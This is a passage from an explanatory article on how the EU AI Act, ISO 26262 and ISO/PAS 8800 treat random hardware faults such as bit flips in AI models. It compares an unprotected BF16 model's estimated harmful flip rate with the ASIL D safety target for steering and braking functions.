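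This duty doesn't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An ordinary home assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act applies to cars mainly through separate vehicle legislation.

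Article 15 also doesn't set a maximum fault rate or prescribe a test. A manufacturer could argue that ECC or a regular checksum of the weights satisfies it, and the Act itself doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

Vehicle standards are more precise. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers random hardware failures, including transient ones. It grades safety functions from A to D by the danger if they fail. At level D, which suits functions such as steering and braking, the target is fewer than one random hardware failure that breaks a safety goal per 100 million hours of operation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles and also covers random hardware errors.

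Even at the lower ground rate, the unprotected BF16 model in the earlier example would have a harmful flip about every 33,000 hours. If every such flip broke a safety goal, that would be 3,000 times the rate the level D target allows. A manufacturer would need ECC or other safeguards before giving such a model control over the brakes. If the model only suggests restaurants, a wrong answer breaks no safety goal and the target doesn't apply.

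The European space sector's handbook on machine learning covers safeguards that keep a learned component within safe limits. According to *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, the handbook doesn't yet cover large language models, although some already run in orbit.
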